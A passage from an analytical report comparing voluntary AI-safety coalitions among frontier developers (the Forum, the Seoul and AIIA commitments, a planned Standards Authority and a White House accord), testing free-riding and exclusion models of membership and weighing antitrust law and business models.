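However, Zuckerberg and Huang were reacting mainly to a government-backed regulator that might have been able to impose its rules on Meta and Nvidia. A free-rider would object to that too, because it could no longer avoid the work. Their view of a purely voluntary Standards Authority would distinguish the two models. If they don't mind it, they were probably protecting their freedom to stay out. If they also oppose it, they presumably expect its standards to hurt them even if they never join. Gomez's complaint is the clearest sign of that so far, but he leads a much smaller company, and Meta's position could differ.

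A company outside the Standards Authority drafted the accord, then invited the Authority's three members, and all of them signed, so the accord does not look like the rival group that Bloch's model predicts. It would make more sense as a way to weaken the case for a stricter body, but neither model includes a company that founds a shallow coalition to prevent a deep one.

### Where the two stood in December 2026

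By early December there was no public sign that the Standards Authority had launched, but its planners were aiming for the end of the year or early 2027. Most of what is known about it still comes from anonymous sources.

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are working on a standards body | OpenAI, on the record |
| Its name, tasks, candidates and launch date | Unnamed sources of The Information |
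| The White House told the three to agree first | Unnamed sources of The Information |
| Zuckerberg's call with Trump in August | One unnamed official, through Business Insider |
| The accord's text and signatories | Published by Trump |
| Zuckerberg's drafting of the accord | Unnamed sources of Semafor and Politico |
| Microsoft's and Amazon's reasons for not signing | None known |

The accord has become more demanding since September. A White House task force under Jay Clayton has agreed deadlines with the developers, according to LaCasse's summary of Semafor's reporting. The companies should have their internal safety teams and their arrangements with outside evaluators in place by 31 December 2026. They have until 31 January 2027 to set up board committees and the internal controls that the teams and evaluators will check. The consequences of missing a deadline are unknown.

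Congress may supersede both initiatives. The Democrats take control in January, and Bill Gates has asked Congress for a separate AI regulator with rules for the largest developers. If such a regulator made safety audits compulsory, a company could no longer avoid them by declining to sign.

Until then, the two coalitions overlap most in auditing. The accord's signatories have to choose their outside evaluators before the Standards Authority can certify any. If it opens in 2027 and its certificates come to matter, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could be deciding whether the auditors that Meta, Nvidia and xAI have already hired are good enough. Meta, Nvidia and xAI would then have a strong reason to ask for membership, and the planners would have to decide whether to admit them.

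## The cases compared, and other explanations of who joined

Microsoft and Amazon joined the Forum but not the White House accord, while xAI and Nvidia signed the accord but are not in the Forum. This pattern, which appears only when the coalitions are compared, is a problem for any theory in which firms weigh only the burdens of joining.

### Which firms joined what

A dash in the table means that there is no public sign that the firm joined or that anyone invited it.

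| Firm | Forum | Seoul Commitments | AIIA Commitments | Standards Authority | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Joined | Joined | – | Planning it | Joined |
| Meta | Joined later | Joined | – | – | Joined |
| Microsoft | Joined | Joined | – | – | At the lunch, did not sign |
| Amazon | Joined later | Joined | – | – | Founder at the lunch, did not sign |
| xAI | – | Joined | – | – | Joined |
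| Nvidia | – | Joined later | – | – | Joined |
| Cohere, Mistral | – | Joined | – | – | – |
| Apple | – | – | – | – | – |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | – | Joined | Joined | – | – |
| 01.AI, MiniMax | – | Joined later | Joined | – | – |
| Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, DeepSeek, Tencent | – | Perhaps declined | Joined | – | – |
| Moonshot, StepFun | – | Perhaps declined | – | – | – |

No firm in the table is known to have declined an invitation. The Seoul organisers approached Chinese companies, but their names are not public. Meta's refusal to sign the EU code is the clearest refusal by any of these firms, but the code is not one of the five coalitions.

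Microsoft's seat at the White House lunch does not prove that it could have signed. *Full list of attendees at White House AI lunch* (Isenstadt and Curi, 2026) describes a list of 31 people who had accepted, including investors, government officials and the heads of the software company ServiceNow and the chipmakers AMD and Broadcom. Many of these guests had no frontier model to make promises about, so not everyone invited to lunch was necessarily asked to sign. But Microsoft was a much more natural signatory than ServiceNow, and it probably could have signed.

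Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have joined everything that was plausibly open to them. xAI, Nvidia, Cohere and Mistral have joined only pledges, never an organisation that charges dues. This suggests that they prefer commitments that require little of them, though nobody knows whether the Forum would have admitted them. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon have joined selectively.

If firms differed only in how much burden they would accept, a firm that joined one coalition would also join every less burdensome one, and the membership lists would be nested. Most of them are. The three planners of the Standards Authority belong to both the Forum and the accord, and every member of those two has signed the Seoul commitments. The exception is the Forum and the accord. Microsoft and Amazon joined the Forum but not the accord, while xAI and Nvidia joined the accord but not the Forum. Whichever of the two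 is more burdensome, some firms joined it and stayed out of the other.

So cost alone cannot explain the choices of at least two of the eight firms. Closed entry could explain why xAI and Nvidia are not in the Forum, if the Forum would not admit them. It does not explain Microsoft's choice if Microsoft was free to sign the accord.

### How each coalition scores

The scores below show how well each coalition fits the five earlier predictions. The size scores are based on the pool of eight firms, except the score for the AIIA Commitments, which is based on the nine leading Chinese developers.

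| Coalition | Size | Who controls entry | Why outsiders are outside | Cost of belonging | Later entry and exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum | Both | Both | Unknown | Free-riding | Free-riding |
| Seoul Commitments | Free-riding | Neither | Free-riding | Free-riding | Neither |
| AIIA Commitments | Both | Neither | Unknown | Free-riding | Both |
| Standards Authority | Free-riding | Unknown | Unknown | Exclusion | Unknown |
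| White House accord | Both | Free-riding | Free-riding | Free-riding | Unknown |

Some of these scores are uncertain. The Forum is scored as "free-riding" on later entry because there is no sign that outsiders tried to join, but they could have tried privately. The accord's score for why outsiders are not members is based on Microsoft alone. The Standards Authority's scores for size and cost are provisional because it has not opened and may never run expensive tests.

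"Neither" appears under entry because governments or a state-backed institute recruited the members, and neither model includes recruitment. It appears once more because, under the free-riding model, a member leaves when its promise becomes a burden, but Anthropic and others loosened their promises and stayed on the Seoul list.

Ten cells fit only the free-riding model and one fits only the exclusion model. Five fit both, three fit neither and six are unknown. This count overstates the support for the free-riding model, because four of its ten cells record only that membership imposed little burden, which would also be true if the agreements were a public relations exercise.

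The exclusion model also had little chance of fitting the three pledges, because they give signatories almost nothing that they could withhold from others. Only the Forum and the Standards Authority could reserve benefits for members. Of the ten cells for those two, three favour the free-riding model, one favours the exclusion model, two fit both, and four are unknown. The cases where the exclusion model might be right are mostly those with the least evidence.

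### Does size fall as the cost rises?

The free-riding model's main prediction is that demanding coalitions are small. Four of the coalitions drew on the same pool of eight firms, so their sizes can be roughly compared.

| Coalition | Main cost | Members from the pool of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Standards Authority | Staff and perhaps computing power for testing | 3 |
| Forum | Probably $500,000 a year, plus a record of safety work | 6 |
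| White House accord | Outside audit, internal safety team and board committee | 6 |
| Seoul Commitments | A published safety framework | 8 |

The agreements' sizes are in the predicted order. An outside audit could easily cost more than the Forum's dues, but swapping those two in the ranking would not change the result because both groups have six members. Rugaber and colleagues also noted that the companies were already taking some of the accord's steps or had promised to. The AIIA Commitments, which seven of nine leading Chinese developers signed, fit the prediction as another pledge that requires little of its signatories.

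The Seoul Commitments rank as the least demanding pledge only if we judge them by what signatories went on to do. If we take the promise to abandon a dangerous model literally, they are the most demanding, and they would also have the most signatories. But in that case we should count only the firms that took the promise seriously. By December 2025, five of the eight had frameworks with capability thresholds and conditions for halting both release and development. Five is between the Standards Authority's three and the Forum's six, so the order would hold again.

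This is still very little evidence. If size were unrelated to cost, the numbers 3, 6, 6 and 8 would fall in the predicted order one time in twelve. Without the Standards Authority, which has not launched, the chance rises to one in three.

Those odds also assume that the coalitions are independent, but they are not. The eight firms hold 23 memberships in these four coalitions, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI account for 12 of them. A framework a company wrote for the Seoul deadline also helps it meet the Forum's entry rules. The accord followed a failed attempt to create a regulator, and some of the same executives were involved in both.

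The pool is partly circular, because it consists of the firms in the Forum or the accord. Adding Cohere, Mistral and Apple would give sizes of 3, 6, 6 and 10 out of 11, which leaves the order unchanged. The count can't correct for firms that were never invited. If the White House asked only three companies to plan a standards body, the number three reflects the government's choice and is not evidence about free-riding.

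### Governments that recruit or threaten

A government can affect membership by asking particular companies to join, or by threatening a law if too few do. The two work differently.

Recruitment explains Samsung's signature in Seoul better than either coalition model does. Samsung had no frontier AI model, so it had little safety work to avoid and little to gain on its rivals, and its home government was co-hosting the summit. Recruitment does not explain why Meta refused to sign the EU code, even though the European Commission wanted it to sign and the code offered signatories easier dealings with regulators.

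The free-riding problem also weakens the threat of regulation as a reason to join. If a voluntary pledge persuades Congress not to pass a law, companies that did not sign escape the law too. Microsoft and Amazon may benefit from the accord in this way without hiring its auditors. The threat works best when each company believes that its own refusal would lead to the law, which is more plausible for Google or OpenAI than for Mistral.

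The government's position also changed what the companies proposed. Stan reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic wanted federal oversight before they planned a body of their own. Companies that wanted only to avoid regulation would be unlikely to ask for it first, unless they expected to influence the regulator.

Changes of government can help distinguish these explanations from the models. The Forum formed under President Biden and kept all six members after President Trump took office in January 2025. That seems to suggest that government pressure was not the main reason to belong, but the three-year commitment probably bound the founders until July 2026. All four founders still supported the Forum's work in November 2026, so they seem to have stayed by choice.

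The next test comes in January 2027, when the Democrats take control of Congress and a binding law becomes more likely. If Microsoft and Amazon sign the accord soon afterwards on unchanged terms, the threat of regulation would be the best explanation. If nobody joins or leaves, that explanation would look weaker.

### What antitrust law allows rivals to agree

American law bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts almost automatically condemn some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or limit output. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits to it. A shared test for dangerous biological knowledge would probably come under the rule of reason. A joint decision to develop models more slowly looks more like a limit on output.

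Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini have already sued over such a decision. In their lawsuit of 18 September 2026, they accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI of an illegal deal to slow down. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the suit relies largely on Amodei's essay of 12 September and the other leaders' public replies that day. The plaintiffs object to rivals that "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", not to a company slowing down by itself. They may struggle to prove an agreement, since nobody publicly set a date or a limit.

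Good intentions might not protect the companies from antitrust liability. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected the National Society of Professional Engineers' argument that its ban on competitive bidding kept buildings safe. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), one member of a panel of antitrust experts asked about AI safety cooperation said this ruling arguably stops courts from weighing safety against competition at all.

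Amodei had asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for some safety conversations, while Altman thought the companies could begin without one. AI companies have since asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption covering a coordinated slowdown, a request the administration dismissed as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The administration's criticism is close to Gomez's complaint about a cartel, and in effect it was claiming that the exclusion model is right. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption.

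The administration does not oppose all cooperation, however. When Trump announced the accord, he said the companies were "really going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Rivals that police one another have to exchange information and agree on standards, which is what their antitrust lawyers worry about.

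Few of the Chamber's experts wanted an exemption either. Most often, they said that existing law was adequate but official guidance would help. Several suggested a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies in advance whether it would challenge a plan. One expert warned that industries have often written anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argued in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers already have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

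In December 2024, the U.S. Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which dated from 2000. They were still working on new ones in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). The Forum's members therefore had no current guidelines to follow when they signed their information-sharing agreement in March 2025, which may be one reason it took a year to prepare.

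European guidance is more specific about standards. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, a standard will normally not restrict competition if four conditions hold:

- Any competitor can take part in writing it.
- The procedure is transparent.
- Nobody has to comply with it.
- Anyone can use it on fair terms.

A Standards Authority in which three companies wrote rules for the rest would fail the first condition. It could still be lawful, but its members would have to defend it on its merits. European law therefore gives them a reason to open membership that neither economic model includes. The EU is unlikely to welcome limits on competition itself, since its antitrust chief has argued that competition in AI reduces risk, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. An American official quoted in the same article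 wanted to hear more about safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem.

Antitrust law best explains why the leading AI companies have not formed a coalition to slow down. The leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all publicly supported slowing down, but they have announced no agreement to do it. The free-riding model predicts that such a demanding coalition would have only two or three members, whereas antitrust risk is a reason not to form one at all. The companies' wish for Chinese developers to stop at the same time is another reason.

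Fear of antitrust claims does not explain who signed the accord. If it did, we would expect the companies being sued to stay out and the others to sign. Instead, all four defendants signed 11 days after the lawsuit, while Microsoft and Amazon, which the plaintiffs had not sued, did not sign. The president's sponsorship may have reassured the signatories, although it does not stop private customers from suing.

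This explanation is hard to separate from free-riding in general, because both discourage the deepest agreements most. A favourable business review letter would help tell them apart. If the companies received one for a coordinated slowdown and still did not agree to slow down, the law was probably not what had stopped them.

### What each company sells

The eight firms make money from AI in different ways, so a safety rule that suits one can hurt another's business. OpenAI and Anthropic mainly sell access to their own models. Microsoft and Amazon also sell computing power and other companies' models, and Nvidia sells chips to nearly everyone.

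The executives' public views broadly match their interests. In *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives*, Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported that Huang and Zuckerberg had played down fears of runaway AI and stressed each company's responsibility for its own products. Huang's company profits when more developers train more models, and Meta built much of its position in AI by giving models away. But the two men may simply believe what they say, and their companies signed the accord anyway.

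Nvidia's business model explains its absence from the Forum better than free-riding does, since Nvidia helped found two other bodies that work on AI security. It is less clear whether its business model also explains the absence better than the exclusion model does, because the Forum's members could have turned Nvidia away.

Selling chips does not explain why Nvidia signed the accord. The heads of AMD and Broadcom had also accepted invitations to the lunch, but neither company signed. Nvidia is a more serious developer of models than either, so its signature probably had more to do with that work, or with Huang's part in preparing the text.

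If business models explain who joined, a company's memberships should change when its business does. xAI could provide a test, because publishing the weights of its Grok models would give it less reason to join the Forum. If it applied after publishing the weights of its newest models, its business model could not explain the application.

### Where the models' assumptions fail

The basic models treat all firms as identical, but Anthropic and Nvidia disagree about how dangerous AI is. Suppose that in the ten-firm example, one firm values each unit of safety effort at 2 and another values it at 1. If they form a coalition that counts both firms' benefits, each has to supply 3 units. Leaving aside the other eight firms, whose effort does not change, the less worried firm gets 1.5 in the coalition and 2.5 if it leaves, so it would leave, whereas two identical firms would have stayed together.

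The two firms can still cooperate on less demanding terms. If the worried firm supplies 2.5 units and the other supplies 1.25, both do better than they would alone. A worried company may therefore have to accept an agreement that suits a less worried one. That would be consistent with Amodei signing a text that Zuckerberg drafted, while Amodei said that the way to address AI's risks was "still under discussion", as Rugaber and colleagues reported.

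The models also assume a fixed pool of firms that know who their competitors are. But eight months after its White House visit, Inflection was no longer a frontier developer, and xAI, which was two weeks old when the Forum began, had one of the strongest models two years later. In Bloch's model, founders can work out the best size for their group because they know how many firms there will be. The Forum's founders could not have known this, so a group that was the right size in 2023 could be too small by 2026 even if nobody had made a mistake.

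In most of the models, a firm belongs to one coalition at a time. Here, 34 firms hold the 52 places in the five coalitions, so some belong to more than one. This overlap makes joining easier, because one safety framework or audit can satisfy several agreements. It could also make promises easier to enforce. For example, the Forum's members could withhold confidential warnings from a member that broke its Seoul promises, though there is no sign that they have ever done this.

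Finally, the models assume that members do what they agreed to. The Seoul Commitments have 20 signatories, but only 12 have published a framework, and six of those frameworks had thresholds and both kinds of halting condition. A comparison with the predicted coalition size could use any of these three numbers. The White House accord may be just as hard to measure, since its outside evaluators will report to a committee of each company's own board.
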